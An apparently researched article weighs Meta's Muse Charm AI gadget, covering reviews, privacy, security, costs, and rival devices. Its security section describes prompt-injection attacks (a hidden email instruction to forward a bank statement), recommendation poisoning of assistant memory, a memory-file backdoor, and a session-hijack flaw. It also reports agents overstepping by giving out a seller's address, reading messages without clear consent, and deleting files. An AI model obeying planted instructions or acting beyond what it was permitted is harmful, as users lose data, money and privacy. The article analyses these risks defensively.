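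The faults Gurman found are stronger evidence about the Charm itself. He couldn't use it for ordinary calls or video chat, and its support for iMessage and WhatsApp was limited. An iPhone handles all of these. The Charm's audio also stuttered on weak connections, which may be the most serious fault for Meta's purposes, since people use the device mainly by voice. A phone user with a poor signal can type a request and read the answer, but the Charm has no keyboard.

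### Two shorter trials

The warmest early account is based on a much shorter trial. Lance Ulanoff tried a Charm with someone who had owned it for a day, and described it in TechRadar's *I just met Meta’s Muse Charm*, published on 2 December. The headline calls the device "fun, useful, and not at all weird", and Ulanoff found it "instantly more compelling" than any other AI hardware he had used. He thought it felt more substantial in the hand than he expected, like a smooth black rock, and that its screen was sharp and colourful.

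Ulanoff attributes his reaction to the mix of cuteness and utility and to his existing relationship with Muse. That relationship complicates his verdict, because some of his affection may be for an agent he could already use without a Charm. A single session with a friend's new gadget is also weak evidence of whether either of them would still be carrying it in February.

Josh Rubin had carried a Charm for a little longer, about three days, when Cool Hunting published his article *Slow Is Smooth* (2026). He had interviewed two of the device's designers, Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino, on 30 November. He wanted to know whether the Charm could be useful "without being handed our data". This is a hard test for a device that competes with a phone, because an agent without connected accounts can do little more than search the web, which a phone does well on a bigger screen.

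Ulanoff and Siegler disagree less than they seem to, because Ulanoff compared the Charm with other AI gadgets and Siegler compared it with Apple's products. The Charm could be the best AI gadget so far and still be worse than an iPhone at everything it does. They do disagree about whether it is useful or just a novelty, and Gurman's errands support Ulanoff on that point. But someone who already owns a phone will care more about whether the Charm is *more* useful than the phone, and Gurman's list of missing functions supports Siegler's view that it isn't.

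### Getting to Muse

The table compares the Charm with a typical phone and a typical cellular smartwatch, which has its own mobile connection.

| | Muse Charm | Phone | Cellular smartwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach Muse | Press the button, speak | Take it out, unlock it, open the app, speak | Raise the wrist, open the app, speak |
| Use without a phone nearby | Yes, after setup | Not applicable | Yes, though some apps still need the phone |
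| Ordinary calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging | Limited iMessage and WhatsApp | Full, though iMessage needs an iPhone | Texts, with other services depending on the watch |
| Cameras | 5 megapixels front, 9 rear | Front and rear, usually sharper | Usually none |
| Battery | Up to 24 hours | About a day | About a day, longer on some models |

The Charm needs the fewest steps. Gizchina lists the button press and the fingerprint check as separate steps, but Cool Hunting, whose writer was carrying a Charm, describes a single touch.

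Using a phone can take fewer steps than the table lists. Some iPhones have an Action Button, a physical button that the owner can set to open an app. An owner who sets it to open Muse doesn't have to look for the app, but still has to get the phone out and unlock it. Sorrentino explained the thinking behind the button to Cool Hunting in 2024, when he worked at Apple.

Meta's main reply is that the Charm is faster to reach. Compared with a phone set up like this, it saves only the time it takes to get the phone out and unlock it. TechSpot points out that the Charm is also small enough to misplace. A watch is already on its owner's wrist, so the Charm's only advantage over it may be skipping the step of opening the app.

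Nobody appears to have published a controlled timing test, and Meta gives no timings on its product page. An observer could easily run a test by timing how long several people take to get Muse listening on a locked phone, a Charm and a watch, each kept wherever they normally carry it. The test should also time the reply, because on a weak connection a slow or stuttering answer could easily waste more time than the button saves.

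### Leaving the phone at home

The Charm's own connection is most useful when there is no phone around, but that is also when being unable to make calls is the biggest drawback. GeekRadar warns that it can't replace a phone for someone who needs to be reachable or to call for help. Suppose a runner carrying only a Charm twists an ankle a few miles from home. The runner could ask Muse to email a friend or look up the nearest clinic, but could not call the friend or an ambulance.

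A cautious runner would therefore take a phone as well, and would gain only the few seconds the button saves. Some people will accept the risk of leaving the phone behind on a short walk, and others will give up calls for an hour without social media. The Charm suits them better than it suits anyone who would feel uneasy without a phone.

A cellular smartwatch is a stronger rival here than a phone. It can make ordinary and emergency calls when the phone is at home, and it's harder to leave behind because it's worn on the wrist. But it needs its own mobile plan, and many people don't own a cellular watch.

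It is also unclear how well Muse works on a watch. Horne reported that Bosworth was interested in watches. That could mean Meta sees its current watch software as a start, or Bosworth may have been thinking of Meta's own delayed watch.

The cameras are the one weak spot in Siegler's claim that other devices do everything better. An owner can hold the Charm up to an item in a shop and ask Muse about it or have it added to a shopping list, an example Gizchina gives. Most watches have no camera, so a watch owner would have to describe the item aloud. A phone has a better camera, but only helps if the owner has brought it. The cameras therefore give the Charm an advantage when the phone is at home, but this is a narrow use, and none of the early testers is known to have relied on it.

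GeekRadar suggests another kind of owner, who keeps the Charm at a desk or around the house as a button for Muse and uses it over Wi-Fi. This owner doesn't need 5G and probably has a phone or computer within reach too, so convenience would be the only reason to use the Charm.

The devices differ little in battery life. Meta's maximum of 24 hours matches Apple's figure for the Apple Watch Series 11, released in 2025, though the companies measure it differently. Having another device to remember to charge matters more in practice, since most Charm owners will already be charging a phone, and possibly a watch, every night.

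### Which faults an update could fix

Some of what Gurman found missing may be unfinished. According to Cool Hunting, the design studio's first hires arrived only in February 2026, and the team went from a 3D-printed experiment to a product in under a year. Meta can add software to Charms it has already sold, so a fault in December may not be permanent.

WhatsApp is the clearest case. Meta, which owns it, says fuller support on the Charm is in development. The gap is awkward because Meta released an Apple Watch app in November 2025 that lets people read and answer WhatsApp messages from the wrist. Encryption may be an obstacle, since WhatsApp scrambles messages so that only the devices in a conversation can read them, while Muse works on a computer in Meta's cloud. Meta would have to decide whether that computer may count as one of the user's devices.

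The lack of video chat looks fixable too. The Charm has a front camera, a screen, microphones, a speaker and a data connection, which is all the equipment a basic video call needs. It could also make voice calls over the internet, as WhatsApp does on a phone. Video calls would be possible even though the 2-inch picture would be small and long calls would presumably drain the battery.

To add ordinary calls, Meta would have to replace the Charm's data-only service with a carrier service that includes a phone number for each device, which an update alone could not do. Emergency calling would also depend on the carrier. It is not publicly known whether the Charm's radio could handle such calls.

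Muse can have some calls made on a user's behalf, but that is different from letting the user make a call. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal posts showing that contractors had placed some of these calls. A Charm owner might therefore be able to have a table booked by phone but not be able to call the restaurant themselves. This could be useful for errands, but it doesn't help someone who wants to talk to family.

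iMessage is mostly out of Meta's hands. Apple keeps the service for its own devices and has acted against companies that tried to extend it. In December 2023 it blocked Beeper Mini, an app that had brought iMessage to Android phones. Meta could look for partial workarounds, and its better relations with Apple might help, but full support would need Apple's consent.

The stuttering audio probably has more than one cause. Software could make speech smoother by storing a second or two of it before playback, but every reply would then start later. The Charm could also show the answer as text when the signal drops. Neither change would improve the signal. The Charm's small case has less room for antennas than a phone's, so it may get worse reception in the same spot, but confirming this would require a side-by-side test.

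The small screen is the hardest limit to get around, since no update can make room on it for a long email.

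## The case against giving Muse this much access

Muse's other critics think Meta is asking for too much access to people's accounts. Some distrust Meta itself, while others worry about the harm an attacker could do with that access, or that Muse could do by mistake. The Charm also has cameras and microphones, which can record people nearby who never agreed to use Muse.

### What Meta can see

Muse needs far more information about its users than Facebook or Instagram have access to, as SiliconANGLE points out. Instagram records which posts a person lingers on, but an inbox may hold ten years of receipts, medical letters and messages from people who use no Meta product. Muse can even connect to a user's car, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's account of the agent's security.

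Meta stores all of this on Muse Secure VM, the user's virtual machine in its cloud. Meta's policies forbid the company to look inside, but David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired that it would be technically possible. The user's privacy therefore depends on Meta following its own policies. Meta could change them, an employee could break them, or a court could order the company to hand over data it can read.

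Sheasha writes that Muse also sends limited data out of the virtual machine for inference (running the AI model) and telemetry (reports on how the software is working). If a user asks Muse to summarise a doctor's letter, the text presumably goes to the Meta servers that run the model.

Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* (2026) warns. The setting is called "Help improve our AI models", according to Skimwire. Opting out before connecting an inbox is safer, because opting out later may not undo any training Meta has already done.

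Meta makes a stronger promise about advertising, saying that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data in the virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. But Meta does use chats with Meta AI, its older chatbot, to target ads and offers no way to opt out, according to My Privacy Blog's *The social media giant just monetized your chatbot interactions*.

A Charm owner could easily confuse Muse with Meta AI, because setup requires both apps. Asking Meta AI about hiking boots may lead to boot ads on Instagram, while Meta says that asking Muse the same question won't influence the ads the owner sees.

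The promise also does not cover data that Meta receives from shops. When Muse buys the boots, the shop may report the sale to Meta, as many shops do to find out whether their advertisements worked. Meta's ad systems could then receive a record of the purchase, just as they could if the user had bought the boots in an ordinary browser.

Muse has no ads, but Alexandr Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in more money. Meta could earn a commission on purchases without showing ads or breaking its promise.

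### Jarrow's argument and Meta's record

Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, objects to Meta more than to the software. According to ABC News, he wrote on Substack that he would not trust the company with "this level of access and control" and pointed to its history of handling user data.

IT168's *Meta推出个人AI代理Muse* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, lists much of Meta's history of privacy problems. In 2011 Facebook, as the company was then called, settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, over making private information public without users' consent. In 2019 the FTC fined it a record $5 billion for further privacy violations. The same year, it emerged that Facebook had stored millions of users' passwords unencrypted. The article also covers the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside firm obtained data on millions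 of users without their permission.

In a 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had asked people for phone numbers to make their accounts more secure, then also used the numbers for advertising without properly telling them. Muse users now rely on Meta to keep another kind of sensitive data away from its ad business.

Meta's record makes its promises about Muse less credible than the same promises from a company with a clean record, particularly because users cannot check them. The record does not show that Meta is breaking those promises.

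Zuckerberg responds that Meta designed Muse "from the ground up for privacy and security", and cites the separate store for passwords and card numbers. The store is a good answer to the worry that Muse will leak a password, but it does little to address Jarrow's objection, because Meta built the store and runs the computer it is on.

Meta has also accidentally left AI chats exposed. An earlier newsletter from the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes a flaw that the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found in Meta AI, not Muse. Each time a user edited a prompt, Meta gave the prompt and its answer new identification numbers. Hodkasia could see other people's prompts and answers by changing those numbers. Meta fixed the flaw. Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine, which should make this kind of exposure less likely.

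### What Muse Confidential VM would change

Meta's best reply to Jarrow is Muse Confidential VM, which it has promised but apparently not released. Only the user would hold the key, so Meta couldn't read anything in the virtual machine, including conversations, even if it changed its policy.

The planned version depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. The chip decrypts data only inside this area, so the company that owns the server can run a program there without being able to read its data. Users would keep their keys on their own devices. Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working with Meta on the technology, according to Wired's launch story, which Fast Feed reposted. His involvement makes the plan more credible, since he built his reputation on software that doesn't require users to trust its operator.

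Meta would also have to protect the data that Muse sends out for inference, or the company might still be able to read it on its way to the model. If only the user has the key, losing it could also mean losing everything Muse has remembered. Meta would need to provide a safe way to recover the key and explain whether a Charm holds a copy.

Confidential VM would also leave some risks unchanged. An airline would still receive the passenger's name, a friend would still receive an email sent by mistake, and a malicious web page could still try to mislead the agent.

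In September Meta said Confidential VM would arrive "later this year", but by 5 December there was no sign of a release. The first Charm owners are therefore using a version whose data Meta can technically read. Zuckerberg described the stronger protection as "for those who want it", so users may have to turn it on themselves.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Even a user who trusts Meta completely would have to worry about prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides text in a web page, email or file to make an AI agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. For example, Muse might be searching an inbox for a hotel booking when it opens a message with white text on a white background telling AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement to the attacker's address. The user wouldn't see that text, but the model would read it with the rest of the message.

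The attack works because a language model receives both its user's request and the contents of the email as text. Developers can train a model to resist instructions that appear where they shouldn't, such as in an email, but they have found no way to make this work every time.

A chatbot that falls for the trick might give its user a bad answer, but an agent with access to email and payments could send the bank statement or buy something. Meta's own guidance on agent security, published in October 2025, addresses this risk with the "Agents Rule of Two". Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the following: exposure to content that strangers may have written, access to private data, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside world. A person or some other reliable check should oversee any agent that needs all three.

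To book a trip, Muse must read websites, see the user's calendar and make payments. By Meta's own standard, the safety of an agent that does all three depends on oversight, which for Muse comes from Sentinel and from the user's approval of sensitive actions. The weak points are the actions that Sentinel allows without the user's approval and the requests that a hurried user approves without reading.

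Sheasha writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, so Meta designed the system on the assumption that an attack may already be under way. Separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. These run outside the walled-off part of the virtual machine where Muse works, so an attacker who misled Muse would not automatically control them as well.

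Meta also pays outsiders to find flaws, through a bug bounty programme it opened to everyone on the day Muse launched. The programme awards up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Meta presumably thinks such attacks are possible, since it offers that much for them. The bounty gives skilled people a reason to look for flaws, but it isn't evidence of how often they find them.

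### Tests and attempts in 2026

No independent researcher appears to have published a success rate for prompt injection against Muse. The closest evidence comes from other assistants.

Microsoft (2026) looked for a commercial version of the trick, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, with a ready-made prompt in the link. When a visitor clicks, the assistant receives a request for a summary and an instruction to favour the company in future, which it may store in its memory. Other versions hide the instruction in a document, an email or the web page itself. Over 60 days the researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*.

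The numbers include attempts whether or not they succeeded, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviours people had reported earlier. But the study does show that ordinary businesses, not just criminals, have started to plant instructions for AI systems. This matters for an agent that remembers things and shops. If a travel site got Muse to remember it as the most reliable place to book, Muse could favour that site in every later flight search. Sentinel might not flag the purchase, because nothing about it would look unusual, and the user would approve it willingly.

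Researchers from UC Berkeley, the National University of Singapore, Tencent and ByteDance tested a more destructive attack on OpenClaw, a rival agent that also manages email and files. They used four leading language models, SuanNi reports in *How Tiny Memory Files Turn AI Assistants into Hackable Backdoors*. OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in plain text files and loads them at the start of every session. One hidden line in one of those files could make the agent leak secret keys or erase a disk.

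Muse could be vulnerable to a similar attack. It also has a long-term memory, and Sheasha describes it as an agent that builds its own tools and "edits itself". Meta's design should limit the harm, though. Muse doesn't hold real credentials, so it has fewer keys to leak, and its files are on a virtual machine in the cloud instead of the user's own laptop. The OpenClaw test is a good guide to what researchers should try on Muse, but it doesn't measure how likely the attack is to work there.

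### Wardle's attack on the Mac app

Patrick Wardle, who used to work for the US National Security Agency and founded the Mac security non-profit Objective-See, advised people not to install Muse. He warned that the access it needs "can let local malware/attackers invisibly hijack" a person's "digital life".

The flaw he disclosed on 21 September was in Muse's Mac app. The app had a hidden setting that controlled where it sent dictated speech for transcription. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) explains that malware already running on the Mac could change this setting, so that the next time the user tapped the microphone and spoke, the app sent the speech to the attacker instead of Meta. The attacker also received the user's authentication token, which proves to Meta's servers that the user has signed in, and could use it to give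 Muse orders.

Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make it start scanning for nearby Bluetooth devices, according to Columbus (2026) in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.

Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. Singleton played down the flaw, saying it wasn't a remote exploit because the attacker already had to be running code on the Mac. Wardle answered that a remote attacker could do that by tricking the user into pasting in a single command, a common scam known as ClickFix. Both points are fair. An attacker couldn't have used the flaw to break into a Mac, but one who was already in could have used it to take control of the user's email and calendar.

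The Charm did not exist as a product when Wardle disclosed the weakness, and nobody is known to have found the same one in it. The Charm runs its own operating system and has one purpose, which should give malware fewer ways in than a Mac full of other software. But a stolen token gave control of the agent, and each user has the same agent on every device. A Charm owner with a vulnerable Mac app would have been exposed even if they used the agent only through the Charm.

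Columbus reports that the attack did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud, but Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, describes an earlier flaw in them that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. In a VM escape, someone breaks out of their own virtual machine and into the system around it. Meta fixed the flaw before the public could use Muse, as a company should, but a last-minute repair to the main protection for each user's data is not very reassuring.

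Meta also added clearer safety warnings to Muse in late September after an outside researcher reported a vulnerability, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The warnings may help people decide what to connect, but they don't make the connections safer.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Muse can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove for half an hour to collect the keyboard and left angry and empty-handed, because Muse hadn't told the seller that anyone was coming.

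This happened without a hack or a leaked password. Muse was allowed to message buyers, and sellers often give out an address for collection. Software that checks whether an action is permitted may still allow one that is a bad idea.

A technology columnist also reported that Muse had read his private messages without his explicit permission. It probably did so through the Mac app, which can read Apple's Messages if the user allows it, since iPhone apps ordinarily can't. He may have agreed to a broad request during setup without realising that it covered his messages, and other users could do the same.

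These are anecdotes about an agent that had passed 2.5 million downloads within 13 days of its launch, so they can't show how often it goes wrong. Columbus describes a small test in which VentureBeat, the technology site he writes for, connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet and asked it to add a row of data, which it did correctly in nine seconds. That speed is convenient, but a user who relies on the audit trail may only find out about a mistake after Muse has made it.

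Meta employees have had problems after giving AI agents this kind of access. Summer Yue described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios. Sheasha says that when his team first let Muse run unattended with their inboxes and calendars, it "didn't always work out as planned".

Newer models may make fewer errors. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, released in the autumn, to avoid sharing private information without permission and to check with users before important actions. The company still acknowledges errors in reasoning over several steps and recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Giving out a home address is irreversible, but few people would think of it that way until something went wrong.

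Users can reduce most of these risks by giving Muse less access, but this makes the agent less useful. They could, for example, let it search for flights but make the bookings themselves.

### People who never agreed

All of these risks come with Muse on any device, including the free phone app, so buying a Charm adds few new ones for someone who already uses Muse. The Charm is one more object to lose, though, and it is connected to an account full of private information. Its fingerprint sensor should help if it keeps strangers from using the agent, not just from waking the screen.

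The Charm also puts cameras and microphones in an unfamiliar shape. Meta told CNBC that they turn on only when the user activates them, which should rule out the worst fear, a device on a keychain that listens all day. That is less reassuring for people nearby, because the owner decides when to activate them.

Meeting notes are the most likely source of trouble. An owner could press the button once at the start of a meeting and leave the Charm on the table for an hour. US federal law generally lets someone record a conversation if one participant agrees, but California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. An owner who takes notes on a call between two states may not know which rule applies. Asking everyone first, as Skimwire suggests, is the safe course.

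A light that comes on during recording would at least let other people know they are being recorded. Meta's smart glasses have one, but the company's product page for the Charm doesn't mention one, though the device may still have it. The Charm's screen can show live meeting notes, which may warn people who can see it.

Few people would recognise the Charm, a small rounded square on a bag strap, as a camera. Phones can record meetings too, and most don't have a recording light, but someone who sees a phone held upright at a party will guess that its owner is filming.

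Meta has also given bystanders some reason for suspicion. In June 2026 it removed face-recognition code from its smart glasses one day after outsiders discovered it, according to Techlore's news roundup *Meta Hid Face-Recognition Code on 50M Phones, The UK's Device-Scanning Ultimatum*. There is no evidence of such code in the Charm. But a promise about when the cameras turn on doesn't cover what Meta might later do with the pictures, and an update could add features to devices people already own.

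Other people's information reaches Muse even when the cameras are off. The agent may read email from anyone who writes to a Muse user, and those people may never have been asked. Workers can also connect company accounts to Muse, and Columbus found no central tool that would let a company's security staff see what the agent can reach. Some firms monitor outside apps that employees have authorised through the standard sign-in process, but they would miss a worker who gave Muse an API key, a code that lets one program use another. Both problems exist on every device that runs Muse.

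### A device for adults that looks like a toy

Before the Charm went on sale, AI experts and child-safety campaigners warned that it and Muse create severe risks for children and teenagers, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, published on 13 November. The article compares the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped virtual pet of the 1990s, and argues that its cuddly design makes people less wary.

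The article also refers to "always-on microphones and ambient recording". That conflicts with what Meta told CNBC about the Charm on 1 December, and nobody is known to have caught the device listening when it shouldn't. The point about its looks is stronger, because children will probably want a keychain gadget with a cartoon character on it, whatever Meta intends.

Meta sells the Charm only to adults, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that Muse itself is for people aged 18 and over. But an age limit at the checkout can't stop parents from buying a Charm for their child or handing over their own. The child would then be talking to an agent with access to the parent's email and payment card. Muse would still need approval before buying anything, but the child might be the one who gives it.

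Meta's recent legal record helps explain why campaigners don't want to rely on an age limit. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 29 US states that its social media had harmed consumers, and it was ordered to pay $942 million in a New Mexico case about harm to children, according to IT168. Those cases concern social networks, which work very differently from an agent that books flights. The campaigners' warnings about the Charm are predictions, made before any child could have used one. Meta could test them by publishing how many under-18s it finds using Muse and what it does about them.

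## What the Charm costs over two years

The Charm's $299 price includes a year of mobile data. After that, owners will have to buy data or do without it. They may also want a Muse subscription. Meta has published prices for the subscriptions but not for the data, so buyers can't yet calculate the exact two-year cost. They can still estimate it, because the subscription affects the total much more than any likely data plan would.

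### The free year

The 12 free months start when the owner first activates the Verizon plan, which they must do by 31 December 2027. According to Skimwire, which cites Meta's legal disclosures, the plan covers one device and one Meta account. The owner can't transfer the plan to another account (Hale, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299*).

Someone who buys a Charm for a relative and activates the plan to try it out would apparently tie the free year to the wrong account. A person who buys a used Charm may get no free data. An owner who loses a Charm and buys another may or may not get a second free year, because "one device and one account" could mean one free year per device or one per account.

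The late deadline helps people who will mostly use the Charm at home. For example, they can use it on Wi-Fi for months, then activate the plan before a summer of travel and still get all 12 months.

Meta hasn't said how much data an owner can use in a month before speeds may fall. Google does give limits for a similar offer. Some US buyers of its Pixel Watch 4 with a mobile connection get two years of data from Google Fi Wireless, Google's mobile service, with 500 megabytes a month at high speed. After that the connection slows to 256 kilobits a second, and the plan stops at one gigabyte.

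If Meta's threshold were also 500 megabytes, most people who only talk to Muse would probably never reach it. Compressed speech needs roughly 32 kilobits a second, so 500 megabytes would last more than 30 hours, and the web pages that Muse opens in the cloud use none of this data. But live video at one megabit a second, a modest rate, would use up 500 megabytes in just over an hour, and the slower connection after that could not carry it. Without knowing the real threshold, a buyer who hopes to show Muse things through the camera can't tell whether the free plan will be enough.

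### When the free year ends

Skimwire quotes Meta as saying that, after 12 months, "a paid plan is required to continue cellular service". This suggests that the service stops unless the owner signs up for a plan, and that monthly billing doesn't start automatically. People who activated a Charm on 3 December 2026, the day it reached shops, will need to decide in early December 2027, so Meta or Verizon should have announced a price by then.

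Without a plan, the Charm should work over Wi-Fi or through a phone, as it does for an owner who never set up a carrier account. GeekRadar reports this from Meta's help pages, although Skimwire wrote a day earlier that Meta hadn't explained it.

An owner who lets the plan lapse could therefore still use Muse at home, in the office and anywhere they have their phone with them. They would not be able to use it on a walk without the phone, which is the use Meta advertises. Whether the plan is worth paying for depends on how often they go out with only the Charm. At $10 a month, someone who does so four times a month would pay $2.50 per outing.

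### Muse's subscriptions

Meta sells Muse in three tiers: a free one, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100 a month. It set these prices in September and still charged them in mid-November, according to Keverenge's *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (2026).

The Charm appears to work on Muse's free tier. The only charge after purchase that GeekRadar and TechSpot mention is the mobile plan. Alexandr Wang told Axios at Muse's launch that "the vast majority of users" should be able to do what they need for free, and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of "real power users". His remark is more believable because he had a commercial reason to say the opposite, but he made it before anyone owned a Charm. If the button leads people to use Muse more, as Meta hopes, some may reach the free tier's limit, which is unclear.

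The paid Power tier includes 500 million tokens a week and the paid Maximum tier includes 3 billion, according to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026), which relies on a TechCrunch story. A token is a small piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Maximum costs five times as much as Power for six times the allowance.

An agent uses tokens quickly because the model has to read the page again at each step. If each step takes 20,000 tokens and booking a flight takes 50 steps, one booking uses a million tokens, and the Power allowance of half a billion tokens a week would cover 500 bookings. These figures are only illustrative, and Meta may count tokens differently, but they suggest that errands alone would rarely push a Charm owner past Power. Someone who sets Muse to work on long research tasks in the background could use much more, even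 if each task began with one spoken sentence.

Phone calls are a more likely reason for a Charm owner to subscribe. Since November, US users on any paid tier have been able to have Muse call businesses, which would partly make up for the Charm's lack of ordinary calls. But Owen, again drawing on TechCrunch, warns that many businesses hang up on AI callers. It is also unclear how calls count towards the weekly allowance.

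### Working out the total

Let *p* be the monthly price of mobile data in the second year and *s* the monthly price of the Muse subscription. The cost over two years, before tax, is:

**299 + 12*p* + 24*s***

The data price counts for only 12 months because the first year is free. The subscription counts for all 24.

The value of *s* is $0, $20 or $100. A reasonable assumption for *p* is $10, which is what Comcast's Xfinity Mobile charges each month for a smartwatch line, plus taxes and fees. Xfinity Mobile runs on Verizon's network, so its price is a useful guide, but the two services differ. A smartwatch on Xfinity gets unlimited calls and texts, which the Charm lacks. However, the watch shares the data plan of the phone it is paired with, according to Xfinity, so customers pay the $10 on top of their phone bill. Verizon could charge less for the Charm because the device uses only data,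 or more because Verizon has to supply that data separately.

The table gives the total for several data prices. The first row is for an owner who lets the mobile plan lapse.

| Monthly data price in year two | Free tier | Power | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (no plan) | $299 | $779 | $2,699 |
| $5 | $359 | $839 | $2,759 |
| $10 (assumed) | $419 | $899 | $2,819 |
| $20 | $539 | $1,019 | $2,939 |

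If the $10 assumption is wrong by a few dollars, the total hardly changes, since each extra dollar a month for data adds only $12. Taking Power for two years adds $480, as much as a data plan of $40 a month would. For a buyer worried about the total, whether they will need a subscription therefore matters more than what Verizon will charge.

The larger totals include a subscription that covers Muse on every device, so someone who already has Power would spend the same $480 without buying the Charm. For that person, as for someone on the free tier, the Charm adds $419 over two years, or about $17.50 a month. It is fair to count the subscription as part of the Charm's cost only if the buyer subscribed because of the device.

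Few people will pay for the same things every month. An owner who paid for Power for three months to have Muse make some calls, and otherwise used the free tier, would pay $479 in all. One who waited six months before activating the mobile plan would need to buy only six months of data within the two years, which would lower the free-tier total to $359. However, the Charm would depend on Wi-Fi or a phone for those first six months.

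Some people may also keep the device for less than two years. Skimwire quotes Mark Gurman calling the Charm "version zero of something bigger". If Meta releases a much better model in late 2027 and an owner switches to it, the first Charm will have cost $299 for one year, or about $25 a month.

Gurman also found that the Charm offers little beyond Muse's watch app, according to a summary of his review that Skimwire cites. Someone who already pays for a smartwatch data plan would be buying a second device, and later perhaps a second plan, to do much the same thing.

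### What Amazon gained from a free connection

Siegler's comparison with the first Kindle helps explain why a company would give away mobile data. The Kindle, which Amazon released in November 2007, connected through Sprint, then one of the largest US carriers. Owners had no contract with Sprint and no monthly bill, because Amazon paid for the connection and made its money on books.

The arrangement suited Amazon because delivering a book used very little data. A novel with few pictures takes up about a megabyte, and Amazon sold many new bestsellers for $9.99. In 2010 it began deducting a delivery charge of 15 cents a megabyte from some self-published authors' earnings, which suggests that delivery cost little compared with the price of a book.

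A monthly fee would also have put off many of the people Amazon wanted. Someone who bought four books a year might have cancelled the connection rather than pay for it in months when they bought nothing, and would then have had to copy each book from a computer. Because the connection was already paid for, a reader who finished a novel in bed could buy the next one within a minute.

Meta has a similar reason to include data with the Charm. Most buyers don't know yet how often they will use it, and a second monthly bill could discourage them from finding out. Free data also removes the temptation to save money by using the Charm only on Wi-Fi, where it has fewer advantages over a phone in the same room.

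But Meta earns much less from each use. Amazon made a sale when a Kindle owner used the connection to buy a book, whereas Meta pays for the computing and receives nothing when a Charm owner on the free tier asks Muse to rearrange a meeting. Meta could earn money if the owner later subscribes, or if it starts taking a commission on purchases. Data use is also harder to predict, because an owner who often talks to Muse and uses the camera can use far more data than someone who downloads a lot of books.

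These differences probably explain why Meta's offer is less generous than Amazon's was. The Kindle's free connection had no time limit, while Meta pays for one year of data, or arranges for someone else to, and reserves the right to slow the connection. The Charm's free data is therefore more like a long trial, after which owners should know whether they use the device away from home often enough to pay for a connection.

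### Who pays Verizon

Neither Meta nor Verizon has explained who pays for the free year. Meta may pay Verizon a wholesale price for each active Charm, or the companies may share the cost. Verizon may instead provide the year cheaply or for free in the hope of selling a plan afterwards, since owners must set up a carrier account to activate the service, and customers with accounts are easier to sell to.

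How much Meta pays Verizon for data affects how much it makes on each device. At the $10 a month assumed above, a year of data would be worth $120, or 40% of the Charm's price. Paying that much would leave Meta $179 for parts, assembly, shipping and other costs. A wholesale price would almost certainly be lower, and Meta pays nothing for data if the owner never activates the plan, unless its contract with Verizon sets a minimum.

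The cost of making a Charm is also unknown. Engineers could take one apart to estimate the cost of the screen, cameras, battery and 5G modem, but not the cost of designing the device or writing its operating system. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether Meta sells the Charm at a profit. The "subsidies" that The Information reported in November could have meant a price below cost, which buyers wouldn't recognize as a discount.

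If Meta sold the Charm at a loss, buyers would at first get more than they paid for, but Meta would have a stronger reason to earn the money back later through the data plan, Muse subscriptions or commissions on what the agent buys.

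## What other AI gadgets show about demand

The Charm won't do much for Meta unless people want a separate gadget for AI and keep using it, whatever the company earns or loses on each one. Two start-ups tested this in 2024. Humane sold about 10,000 of its Ai Pins and shut the product down within a year. Rabbit sold ten times as many of its cheaper R1, but few buyers seem to have used it every day.

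### The Humane Ai Pin

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, both formerly of Apple, announced the Ai Pin in late 2023 as a possible replacement for the smartphone. It attached to the owner's clothes and had no screen or apps. Owners talked to it, and it could project text onto their palms.

Humane began shipping the Pin in April 2024. It cost $699, plus $24 a month, according to Lazzaro (2025), in *The downfall of AI startup Humane*. The fee covered mobile data and a phone number. The first year cost $987, more than three times the Charm's $299, although the Pin, unlike the Charm, could make ordinary calls.

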